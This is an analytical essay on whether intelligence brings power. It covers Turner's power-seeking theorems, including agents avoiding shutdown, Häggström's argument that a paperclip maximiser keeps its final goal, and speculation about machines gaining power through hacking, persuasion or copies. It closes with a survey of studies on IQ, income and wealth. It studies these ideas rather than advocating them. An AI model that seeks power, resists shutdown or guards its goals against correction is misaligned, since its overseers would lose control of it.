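POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

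E means the average over reward functions. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s if it acts optimally. R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the formula subtracts because the agent had no control over it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction at the front converts the total to the scale of a single reward.

Suppose the trader doesn't yet know how much she would like living in each of several villages, and each village's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she is in a village with no way out, its POWER is 1/2, the average value of one village. If a road leads to another village where she could settle, she can pick the better of the two, and POWER rises to 2/3. With roads to eight others, it is 9/10. In this example, each added option raises POWER, but by less each time, and POWER never exceeds 1.

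Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments most goals make it best to keep options open. The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose the trader is at a fork where the left road leads to one village and the right road to two, and she must settle in whichever village she chooses. Whenever the left village has the highest value, swapping its value with that of a village on the right makes going right best. Each arrangement that favours left is therefore matched by one that favours right, so left can't be best in most arrangements. If the three values are all different, right is best in two thirds of the arrangements.

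The same reasoning applies to being shut down, which usually leaves an agent with only one state to stay in. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a small example with four states where the agent could stay permanently, one of them a dead end. For at least three quarters of the arrangements of any reward function, the agent gets the highest long-run average reward by avoiding the dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of situations by staying alive but only one by dying immediately. The paper suggests that perhaps one reward function in a million would favour immediate death.

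These figures give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, but engineers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good goals, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also concern agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do, though Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to systems that learn their behaviour. An agent can also gain options without taking them from anyone else, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking reduces other agents' power.

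Even apart from these limits, POWER measures a position, not the intelligence of whoever occupies it. In its basic form, it assumes that the occupant will act perfectly, so a fool and a genius in the village with eight roads have the same POWER. A fool who inherits a fortune gains a great deal of POWER without becoming more intelligent.

Moving from a weak position to a strong one often takes skill, and "gain resources and keep your options open" is a goal we can state and test. It also fits many fears about superintelligence, which concern what a machine could bring about. But achieving it is only a proxy for intelligence, because an agent can also get resources by luck or be given them. Hutter makes a similar point about survival and reproduction. He treats them as key traits of intelligence in a world shaped by evolution, but he doesn't consider bacteria very intelligent even though they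 are very good at both.

### One goal and a stopping point

A defender of open-ended growth could also specify a goal. "More intelligent" would then have a definite meaning, but the agent may soon have all the capability it can use for that goal.

In a simple model, an agent has an amount of capability c. The benefit it gets is 1 − e^(−c), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1, like the benefit of checking a bill again and again for mistakes. Each unit of capability costs 0.1, so the agent's net gain is

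1 − e^(−c) − 0.1c

| Capability | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2.3 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The agent should stop when a little more capability adds as much cost as benefit. The extra benefit per unit is e^(−c), which falls to the extra cost of 0.1 when c is about 2.3. By then the agent has 90 per cent of the possible benefit. Going on to 10 would add almost all of the remaining 10 per cent, but the total cost would then use up the entire benefit.

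When capability costs less, the agent should acquire more of it before stopping. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, it should stop at 4.6 units, where it has 99 per cent of the benefit. If the cost kept halving every year, the best amount would rise by about 0.7 units every year, so the agent's capability would grow forever while the benefit hardly changed.

Rivalry can raise the stopping point much further. Suppose two such agents also compete for a prize worth 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. If both have capability c, a little more raises an agent's chance at a rate of 1/(4c), so each will stop where

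e^(−c) + 1/(4c) = 0.1

This happens at about 3.5. With a prize worth 4, it happens at about 10, the level at which the original goal alone would have given no net benefit. Neither agent gains an advantage from the race, since each still wins half the time, but either would do worse by stopping earlier. Hutter suggests that a tiny lead might decide which agents survive, which would make the contest more extreme and give them even more reason to keep going.

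Uncertainty about the task can also justify extra capability. If there is an even chance that the same benefit will take twice as much capability as the agent expects, the best amount rises from 2.3 to about 2.7. But if there is an even chance that the goal is impossible, the best amount falls to about 1.6, because the effort may be wasted. An agent that doesn't know what it will want later has another reason to build more capability than it needs now, much as the trader has a reason to save.

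The model assumes the benefit of more capability levels off. That suits a goal such as winning one game of chess, but not "make as many paperclips as possible", since another factory is always worth building if building it uses few enough paperclips. A stated goal can therefore support open-ended growth, but only if more capability continues to help achieve it.

### Goals that form along the way

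Weinbaum and Veitas reject the assumption that goals have to come first. They argue that Legg and Hutter's framework takes the agent, its environment and its rewards as given, and so leaves out how an agent comes to have a goal. In their view, intelligence begins before problem-solving, in the process that turns a confused situation into a recognisable problem.

They call this process *open-ended intelligence*. The agent, its goals, and the objects it can recognise take shape gradually as it interacts with other things. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk, who says nothing clearly at first and doesn't begin with a list of things it wants to say. They also describe agents that meet without knowing each other's goals and settle on goals through the meeting. The village trader may have started by swapping eggs with a neighbour, and only later come to want a business.

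This account describes how people acquire goals better than Legg and Hutter's does, and it means nobody has to specify the goal of future growth. But it also removes the standard for calling the change growth. Suppose the trader gives up her stall at fifty to play the fiddle. She is doing badly by the goals she had at thirty and well by her present ones. If she had become better by both sets of goals, we could call her more capable without much argument. When the old and new goals disagree, we need a further reason to say that she has improved and not just changed. Weinbaum and Veitas don't offer a scale for this, and they say that their concept can never be spoken of clearly.

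Hutter suggests that competition would influence which goals machines end up with. In a society of many AI agents with limited computing power, the agents that want more of it would tend to get more and spread at the expense of the others. Before long, most of the remaining agents would want resources, whatever their designers had intended. He also imagines societies in which a single government or collective mind prevents this. Where competition does operate, it provides a goal that nobody chose, but that goal is to acquire resources, so the difficulty with bacteria applies here too.

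### Whether growth and orthogonality use the same intelligence

The argument that superintelligence would be dangerous combines growth in capability with a claim about goals. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal. A machine could be far cleverer than us and have making paperclips as its only goal. As Müller and Cannon state the argument, its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

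Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about superintelligence, it means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities in a greater amount. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a given end, which is essentially Bostrom's instrumental rationality. People can think about whether their goals are worth pursuing, and sometimes change them. If general intelligence includes that ability, Müller and Cannon see little reason to believe that a machine with vastly more of it would stay devoted to paperclips.

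If both premises refer to instrumental intelligence instead, Müller and Cannon think it is unclear why the machine would threaten the whole species. Programs that play chess and Go already find excellent means to a given end, and they don't endanger anyone. Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous only when it realises that things off the board, such as electricity and human opponents, matter too. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than chess.

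They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who keeps redefining the problem. She may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the example partly undermines their comparison, because she changes only her instrumental goals and keeps her final goal of winning the war. A chess computer could similarly start considering its electricity supply as well as the board, without questioning its goal of winning at chess.

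In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal. But suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it decides against the change. Keeping one's final goal is therefore an instrumental goal, like survival, self-improvement and gaining resources.

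Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it could find, but promise to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopted ecosystem protection as its goal. The machine would agree, because changing its goal would leave more paperclips than keeping it.

Häggström's reply depends on the machine having a definite final goal. He recognises that people may not have one, and that our uncertainty about what we want makes us easier to influence. He also concedes that part of his argument is circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending. Someone who agrees with Weinbaum and Veitas that goals form gradually could reject that assumption. Whether machines will have fixed final goals depends on how people build and train them, not on how we define intelligence.

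Müller and Cannon would also be right if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make it act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold, but he doesn't rule it out. Even if they do, he points out, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour our survival. If it required as much pleasure as possible, for instance, a machine might convert our bodies into something that feels pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon still expect that powerful instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

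Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, thinks writers slide from a modest version of the orthogonality thesis to two bolder ones. The modest version is that intelligent machines won't necessarily be friendly. One bolder version is that there is a substantial chance they will be unfriendly. The other is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, which would make it extremely unlikely that we could give machines suitable goals. Häggström's paperclip machine supports the modest version because it describes a possible mind, but it isn't evidence of how many of the machines people build would resemble it.

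Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a charge like Müller and Cannon's against Bostrom's 2014 book, but divides general intelligence into two senses. The first is the ability to do nearly all the mental work that people do, and the second is a single amount of overall mental power. Fodor argues that Bostrom needs the first sense to explain why a machine would be good at science, hacking and persuasion, and the second to explain why its intelligence would grow exponentially. Fodor's third sense is Müller and Cannon's instrumental intelligence, which he says Bostrom relies on to claim that the machine might keep an absurd goal.

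A reader of Fodor's essay replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, so progress could be rapid even without a single quantity to increase. This is a fair answer to the claim that rapid progress makes no sense, but it doesn't establish how fast the progress would be. Exponential growth requires each gain to speed up the next in proportion, and a machine might get better at many things without that happening. The same reader observed that some famous intellectuals have been good at moral philosophy and still wanted terrible things, which is reasonable evidence that skill at ethical reasoning doesn't guarantee good motives, at least in humans.

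Using a word in several senses ruins an argument only if the argument depends on those senses being the same. One machine could do nearly all human mental work, improve quickly and keep a strange goal. But having one of these traits doesn't imply having the others, so someone who predicts all three has to give a separate reason for each.

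## The "why aren't you rich" objection, premise by premise

A forecaster who expects a machine to become both intelligent and powerful has to give a reason for expecting each. The usual challenge is "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" People use it to make three different arguments, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. McCloskey argues that in markets, a well-known way of making money soon stops working. Patel argues that "intelligence" seems to mean either success itself or something that doesn't bring success. The most common argument is that most clever people are neither rich nor powerful.

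### Why a recipe for profit stops working

McCloskey (1990), in *If You're So Smart*, devotes a chapter to the proverb, which she calls the American Question and asks of economists who claim to know what prices will do. Her example in *Voodoo Economics*, an overlapping article, is the price of corn. If an agricultural economist could predict that price better than the market, he could make $500, borrow against his house, and continue until he had $500 million. He isn't rich, so McCloskey concludes that he isn't so smart, at least about corn prices.

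The reason is competition. Suppose corn for delivery next month sells at $4.00 a bushel, and a trader works out that it will be worth $4.10. The standard contract covers 5,000 bushels, so each one she buys at $4.00 will earn her $500. But her purchases push the price up, and so do those of other traders who have worked out the same thing. A contract bought at $4.09 earns only $50, and one bought at $4.10 earns nothing, even though her forecast is still correct, because the price already reflects it.

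Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the same process in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes Super Mario, even though the people selling him the shares also know about Super Mario.

Some economists say the only reason they aren't rich is that they didn't start rich. McCloskey answers that they could pool their money, and that some have tried. In the early 1970s, a group of well-known economists at Stanford and Chicago were sure that interest rates of 6 or 7 per cent had to fall, which would have raised bond prices. Their bankers wouldn't lend them money to bet on it. Rates rose, and the economists lost what they had put in.

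In *The Art of Forecasting*, McCloskey herself limits the argument to profitable forecasts. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and make nothing from it, because nobody will bet against her. In a later column, McCloskey says the question is fair to ask anyone who claims to know the future of something people can speculate on, such as house prices, the Kentucky Derby or the date of the next recession.

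The argument must also allow that some people profit from knowing more. If nobody did, nobody would pay to find things out, and prices would stop reflecting the facts. McCloskey quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's remark that a dentist with a telephone can't compete with people who count the cocoa pods in Africa. Those people presumably profit from what they learn. Yudkowsky and Soares say some of their friends made good money by foreseeing what the COVID lockdowns would do to share prices.

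The proverb is weaker outside financial markets because acting on an insight there takes more than one purchase. In *Quotation of the Day*, the economist Don Boudreaux (DBx 2021) applies McCloskey's logic to scholars who believe in widespread *monopsony power*, an employer's ability to keep wages low because workers have few alternatives. If so many workers are underpaid, he asks, why don't these scholars start companies and hire them? David Henderson had already objected on Econlib (2013) that an academic can buy an undervalued share in a moment, but running a company takes many other skills.

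Henderson learned in the early 1980s, as an economist in the Reagan administration, that spotting an opportunity isn't enough to profit from it. Japan was limiting its car exports to the United States, and the shortage had added $1,500 to $2,000 to the price of each car. He thought he could avoid the limit by shipping cars through Guam. A wealthy government lawyer pointed out that the loophole was all Henderson knew. He didn't know how to finance, ship or sell cars, and his mistakes could easily cost more than the margin. If a venture needs six things to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, it succeeds only about a quarter of the time. A reader of *Boudreaux on Monopsony*, Henderson's later account, argued that the loophole probably didn't exist, because Guam is outside US customs territory.

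Boudreaux's supporters replied that someone with half the necessary knowledge can find a partner with the other half, or sell advice. This strengthens the objection, because it is much harder to explain why nobody has taken an opportunity than why one person hasn't. But a partner has to believe in the idea first. Some opportunities also remain after people take them. Daniel Kuehn, another economist in the discussion, argued that monopsony power can come from the cost of changing jobs, and new employers don't remove that cost.

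None of this shows that a machine couldn't beat today's markets. Yudkowsky and Soares call a market *efficient relative to* a person when that person can't predict its mistakes. A market may be efficient relative to the dentist and still make mistakes that a better forecaster can predict. Henderson's excuse wouldn't apply to a machine that also understood shipping, finance and sales. McCloskey's argument does imply that the machine's advantage would shrink as rivals acquired similar machines. These machines could all forecast far better than anyone alive today without any of them outguessing the others.

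### Patel's dilemma

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) reasons that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence is instead skill with abstract concepts, he suspects it may be even less closely related to extreme power than height is.

The dilemma works only if these are the only two definitions. Legg and Hutter avoid it by averaging over many environments. Another way to avoid it is to adjust for the starting position, as in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would probably beat most people even if he started without a rook. The more pieces he can give up and still win, the better he must be. By this standard, we would credit a ruler only with what he achieves beyond what others would have achieved from the same position, so a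 king who inherits a secure throne and keeps it would get very little credit.

Stalin is still a difficult case, because he was a cobbler's son and started with few advantages. But a revolution puts somebody in charge however much luck is involved, and many other ambitious revolutionaries who started with no more than he did ended up in prison or dead. Because he had only one career, we can't separate his skill from his luck. We would have to see him start again several times.

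We could also define intelligence as Bostrom does, as skill at prediction and planning, whether it's applied to dealing with people or to physics. Brains choose allies and spot liars, just as they do algebra. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nerds don't run the world, but they say they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks. By this definition, Trump and the physicist are both very intelligent, so it's no surprise that other things decide which of them becomes president.

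I think this answers the dilemma as a point about definitions, but Patel also makes a practical point that survives it.

Developers train AI systems on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel argues that skill at these tasks isn't strongly correlated with power. He thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning and left out the authority and trust that matter in politics. He grants that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but denies that an AI will automatically have them if it is better at coding.

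Commenters on the post replied that intelligence can strongly influence power without being the only influence, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably couldn't, but Patel could accept that, because a job can require a certain level of intelligence and still go to whichever of the many people above that level has the most supporters.

### Whether cleverness pays

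The most common version of the objection generalises from people to machines:

1. Most very intelligent people don't become rich or powerful.
2. So intelligence does little to make people rich or powerful.
3. Intelligence would help a machine no more than it helps a person.
4. So a very intelligent machine probably won't become rich or powerful.

People sometimes conclude only that such a machine *need not* become powerful. Trevithick's death in poverty is enough to establish that, but the conclusion is not very reassuring, because the machine may become powerful anyway.

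The first premise is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. Suppose a town has 100 very clever adults and 9,900 others, and one in ten of the very clever gets rich, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Then 90 of the 100 very clever people aren't rich, and 99 of the 109 rich people aren't very clever. The very clever are still ten times as likely as the others to get rich, although both facts seem to support the proverb. A list of poor geniuses can't show this because it doesn't compare the two groups.

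Powerful people may also be smarter than the proverb suggests. Yudkowsky has described a gathering where about half the guests were chief executives and he realised he no longer counted as a prodigy. He admits that the guests were not a random sample, because the organisers were people who would think of inviting him.

Another problem with the second premise is that people want different things. An economist may like being an economist, as Henderson says, and if a physicist never tried to get rich, we can't tell from his lack of wealth whether he could have. But this doesn't excuse everyone, because the economists who bet on bonds were trying to make money and lost it.

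Starting wealth matters as well. An investor who begins with $10,000 and earns 20 per cent a year will need almost 80 years to catch up with one who begins with $10 million and earns 10 per cent, so the better investor will probably die poorer. If she earned 50 per cent a year, she would catch up in about 22 years. A large head start can therefore outweigh a moderate difference in skill for a lifetime, but not a very large difference. The calculation assumes that nobody copies the better investor, which McCloskey wouldn't accept.

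Wealth and power can also depend on permission. If a king leaves his throne to the cleverest of his ten sons, and princes are on average no cleverer than anyone else, then about nine million people in a kingdom of 100 million will be cleverer than the new king. Intelligence decided which prince won, but it didn't help those nine million because they weren't eligible. A machine that can't legally own a company or hold office is in the same position. It might still advise a prince, but the prince would get the throne, and the machine might get some influence over him.

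The evidence about people therefore supports a weaker premise, that intelligence is rarely enough without money, luck or other people's consent. How much it helps has to be measured, and an effect that is modest among people could be large if the differences in intelligence were much larger.

### Mice, people and machines

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third premise because they think the differences among people are tiny compared with the differences between species. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky answers people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or who ask where an AI would get money. He replies that humans, unlike mice, invented both guns and money.

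When people differ little in an ability, it can be hard to see how much that ability matters. In a village where every trader can count, the one quickest at arithmetic may be no richer than the rest. Someone who studied only the successful traders might conclude that arithmetic is useless in business, even though a trader who couldn't count at all would soon be bankrupt.

However, the same example shows why the comparison with mice is inconclusive. Learning to count made a great difference, after which counting faster added hardly anything. The step from mouse to human is below our level, so we can't infer from it how much the next step up would bring. A bear three times the normal size wouldn't necessarily do better, since it would need far more food. Chess engines do show that a step above human ability can be decisive, but chess has exact rules and both sides start with equal pieces.

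Sceptics also doubt that brainpower explains human dominance. Like Chollet, they credit knowledge accumulated over many generations. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on a local fern called nardoo, and died in a place where Aboriginal people had lived for generations. They weren't stupid, but they didn't prepare the fern as the Aboriginal people did, because nobody had taught them how.

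Cooperation adds to what culture provides. Patel notes that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build a global empire, so the benefits of his intelligence went largely to other people.

This is a strong reply to the idea that a single brilliant mind could do what humanity has done, but a weaker reply to Yudkowsky's comparison, because only minds that can learn a culture benefit from it, and a mouse can't learn ours. Intelligence and culture each seem to make the other more useful, so asking which of them produced human dominance may be like asking whether a field's length or its width produced its area.

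The sceptics' explanation may not favour people over machines, either. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with some culture. A commenter on Patel's post observed that a single AI is already a kind of group, because it can copy itself and share memories. Patel expects automated firms, rather than one superior mind, to outcompete everyone else. If human power comes from culture and cooperation, there is less reason to fear a lone genius machine and more reason to fear a large group of copies. The copies would still need people's cooperation, at least at first.

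### Knowing the answer and carrying it out

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good water system looks like. Residents don't want higher bills, water workers don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers don't want anyone digging up the street. The finance minister has other priorities. In some cities, armed gangs buy water cheaply and sell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way to overcome them.

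Fukuyama is right that a plan isn't the same as consent, but "no way" is too strong. Suppose a new system is worth $100 million to residents and costs $60 million to build, while water workers would lose $10 million and the gangs $20 million. The city could compensate both groups and have $10 million left over, so a good negotiator could find a deal. If the gangs stood to lose $40 million, no such deal would exist, however clever the negotiator. Even in the first case, the gangs would have to believe that the payments would continue after they gave up their business. Better thinking could solve some of what Fukuyama calls politics, but some of it is a real conflict of interests, and some depends on trust.

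Fukuyama also argues that inventors have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and that no amount of intelligence can replace this. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, gives one way to measure the limit. If a share x of the time a job takes can't be shortened, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/x times as fast. If a research project spends 80 per cent of its time on thinking and 20 per cent on waiting for materials and running experiments, instant thinking would make it five times as fast.

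Believers in the power of intelligence reply that x isn't fixed. A better thinker might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. If the project could skip half of its waiting and experiments, the limit would rise from five times to ten. Sceptics point out that far more people work in physics now than a century ago, but fundamental discoveries haven't sped up to match. That is some evidence against relying on extra brainpower, though it's indirect, because hiring a thousand more physicists isn't the same as having one who thinks a thousand times better.

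A machine might also not need people's consent. It could look for security flaws in their computers, or hold millions of persuasive conversations at once, which no human can do. The sceptic's best answer is that defenders will have machines too, just as better spam filters followed better spam. If so, a machine's power will depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is and for how long, and we can't determine either from its intelligence alone.

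### Which view each version damages

McCloskey's argument is compatible with both definitions of intelligence. It counts against the prediction that a machine could keep making money from a method others can copy. It especially suits the bounded-skill view, because rivals are part of the environment a skill has to fit. For example, a trader can get poorer without getting worse at trading if everyone else improves.

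Patel's dilemma works against a loose version of the goal-achievement view that judges people by what they achieve in their actual positions, but not against Legg and Hutter's version, which averages performance over environments. It is strongest against anyone who uses tests of abstract reasoning to show that a machine is intelligent, then uses the goal-achievement definition to conclude that it will be powerful. People who hold the bounded-skill view avoid switching definitions in this way if they name the skills they mean, but they still have to find out which skills bring power.

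The argument from clever people counts against anyone, on either side, who assumes that intelligence automatically brings power. It doesn't show that machines will stay weak, because evidence about people can't establish its third premise. The argument also supports the bounded-skill view's emphasis on circumstances, since money, official position and trust explain much of who gets their way. But a machine can acquire some of these, and its owners may already have them.

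## What measured intelligence brings to people and to groups

Researchers can measure how often cleverness leads to wealth or power, at least among people. They usually give a large group a mental test in childhood or youth, then find out decades later what its members earn, own or do.

Most of them report the result as a *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1. If the correlation between test scores and income is 0.2, people who score one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above average will be about 0.2 standard deviations above average in income. At 0, scores would not help predict income, and at 1 they would predict it perfectly.

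### Schooling, jobs and pay

In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had measured people's intelligence first and their success later. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, lists his results beside other researchers' summaries of the same kind, including these:

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 59 |
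| Status of occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Test scores predict schooling well, income modestly and bargaining hardly at all, though the bargaining figure comes from only 862 people. Intelligence accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in income, a share found by squaring the correlation between the two. The low figures for popularity and bargaining fit Patel's suspicion that abstract reasoning has little to do with power. The figures for leadership fit it less well, but they come from groups much smaller than a country.

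The correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and income is low, but income is hard to predict from anything. Parents' income also correlates with it at 0.20, and conscientiousness at only 0.07. The best predictor on Strenze's list is education, at 0.29.

Strenze considers three explanations for the link between scores and success. Clever people may be better at solving problems at work. Well-off parents may raise both their children's scores and their chances. Or schools and employers may simply select people by test scores. Parents' status predicts success no better than the scores do, which suggests that it doesn't explain the whole link. Researchers also find that higher scorers do better among people with similar parents, and that having richer parents helps among people with similar scores. The first two explanations are therefore probably both partly right. Researchers have hardly tested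 the third.

The benefit may also take time to appear. Ganzach (2011) studied people with only 12 years of education. Family background affected only their starting pay, while intelligence mainly affected how their pay changed afterwards. A survey of people in their first jobs would therefore understate the benefit.

### Wealth

Being rich depends on what people own as well as what they earn. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, studied both using a survey that follows a large group of Americans born between 1957 and 1964. Macmillan's *Smart and rich?* reports a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and income among the 7,403 people in Zagorsky's sample. After Zagorsky held other factors constant, each IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. But he found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

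How far this finding supports the proverb depends on what Zagorsky held constant. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that in his analysis each additional year of schooling, beyond a certain point, added more than $2,200 to a person's net worth, while divorce took away more than $28,000. If clever people stay at school longer and schooling makes them richer, comparing people with equal schooling leaves out one of the ways in which intelligence increases wealth. Zagorsky found that clever people are about as wealthy as less clever people in similar circumstances, but clever people in general could still be wealthier than everyone else.

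*The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) compared the test scores of Swedish men who enlisted at about 18 with their tax records from 2005 to 2007, when they were between 30 and 56. Men who scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, about 22 per cent more income from work and about 80 per cent more from capital, such as interest, dividends and gains on property. Holding education constant cut both differences by about half, but the difference in capital income remained substantial after further adjustments for occupation, savings, inheritance and parents. Men with higher scores also earned higher returns on what they owned.

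The two studies measure different things, since capital income isn't wealth, and Bastani and colleagues' main estimates leave out men with no capital income. The way researchers handle large fortunes probably matters too. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (Gladstone and Barrett, 2023) reports average savings of about £37,000 at age 46 in a British sample of 5,858 people born in 1970, although half had £6,000 or less. A few big savers dominate figures like these and can hide a moderate tendency among everyone else. Bastani and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring proportional differences in income. Gladstone and Barrett found that ability at age 10 had a correlation of 0.13 with savings and 0.21 with household income. They also criticise Zagorsky for concluding too much from the lack of a straight-line relationship, since the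 true relationship might be curved.

### Why the cleverest are seldom the richest

These correlations are large enough to matter and small enough to make the proverb look true. Suppose the correlation between ability and wealth is 0.25. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, then

expected wealth = 0.25 × ability

and, in the other direction,

expected ability = 0.25 × wealth

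Someone with an IQ of 130, which is 2 standard deviations above the mean, should on average be 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in wealth. That is about the 69th percentile, which is comfortable but not rich. Someone 4 standard deviations above the mean in wealth, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches, should on average have an IQ of only 115, which is 1 standard deviation above the mean, or about the 84th percentile.

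The calculation converts wealth to a bell curve according to people's ranks, because money is far too unequally distributed to follow one. It also assumes that the relationship is a straight line all the way to the extremes, and that people are scattered around that line in the same bell-shaped pattern everywhere.

On these assumptions, ability still helps a good deal. A person with an IQ of 130 has about a 3 per cent chance of being in the richest 1 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for someone of average ability. Among people whose wealth is 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 9 per cent are in the cleverest 1 per cent. That is nine times that group's share of the population, but most of these very rich people still come from the other 99 per cent because there are so many more of them.

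The same pattern appears in achievements other than wealth. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used test scores for more than a million Swedish men and found that the typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. Garry Kasparov was the best chess player in the world, and his IQ was 135, according to *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. That is around the 99th percentile, so millions of people who are worse at chess have higher IQs.

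### The top of the pay scale

Some researchers think the link between ability and pay disappears among the best paid. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of about 59,000 Swedish men on the military's cognitive test, taken at 18 or 19, with their average pay over 11 years around the age of 40. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023), where the first author works, says that differences in prestige among doctors, judges, professors and members of parliament are unrelated to their cognitive abilities.

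Keuschnigg and colleagues suggest that family resources and luck matter more than ability at the top. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu that shows how luck could have this effect. If one success makes the next more likely, a few early lucky breaks can make a moderately skilled person extremely successful. The most skilled people gain less from such breaks because they would usually have succeeded anyway, and there are few of them. Lucky people of moderate skill can therefore outnumber them among the most successful, and average skill can fall at the very top.

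However, the plateau didn't appear in Finland or Norway. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) summarises their findings. Ability rose fastest with pay among the highest earners. The best-paid 1 per cent scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middling pay, and hardly any of them had very low scores. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö reports that 29 per cent of the best-paid 1 per cent in Finland had the highest of the test's nine grades.

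Terviö doesn't know why Sweden looks different. Swedish top earners may take more of their income as dividends or capital gains, which a study of wages would miss. This would fit Bastani and colleagues' finding that people with higher ability tend to have much more capital income, but nobody has shown that it explains the plateau. Or some future high earners may not have tried hard on the test. The Finnish and Norwegian results show that a plateau doesn't occur everywhere.

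Even without a plateau, the best-paid Finns were far from the cleverest. On average they scored at the 80th percentile on the test, a little below the 84th in the calculation above. Pay can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, Böhm found no improvement in the measured talent of Swedish finance workers, on average or at the top, that would explain their surging pay.

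### Mathematically gifted children

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides the best evidence against a common belief, which Gladstone and Barrett mention, that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the study in the United States in 1971. It selects children of about 13 using the mathematics section of the SAT, a test meant for students several years older.

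In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed up 1,650 of these children, all from the top 1 per cent in mathematical reasoning. By about the age of 50, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. These rates are far above those in the general population, although more than nine in ten of the group had neither kind of job. The group as a whole held 681 patents.

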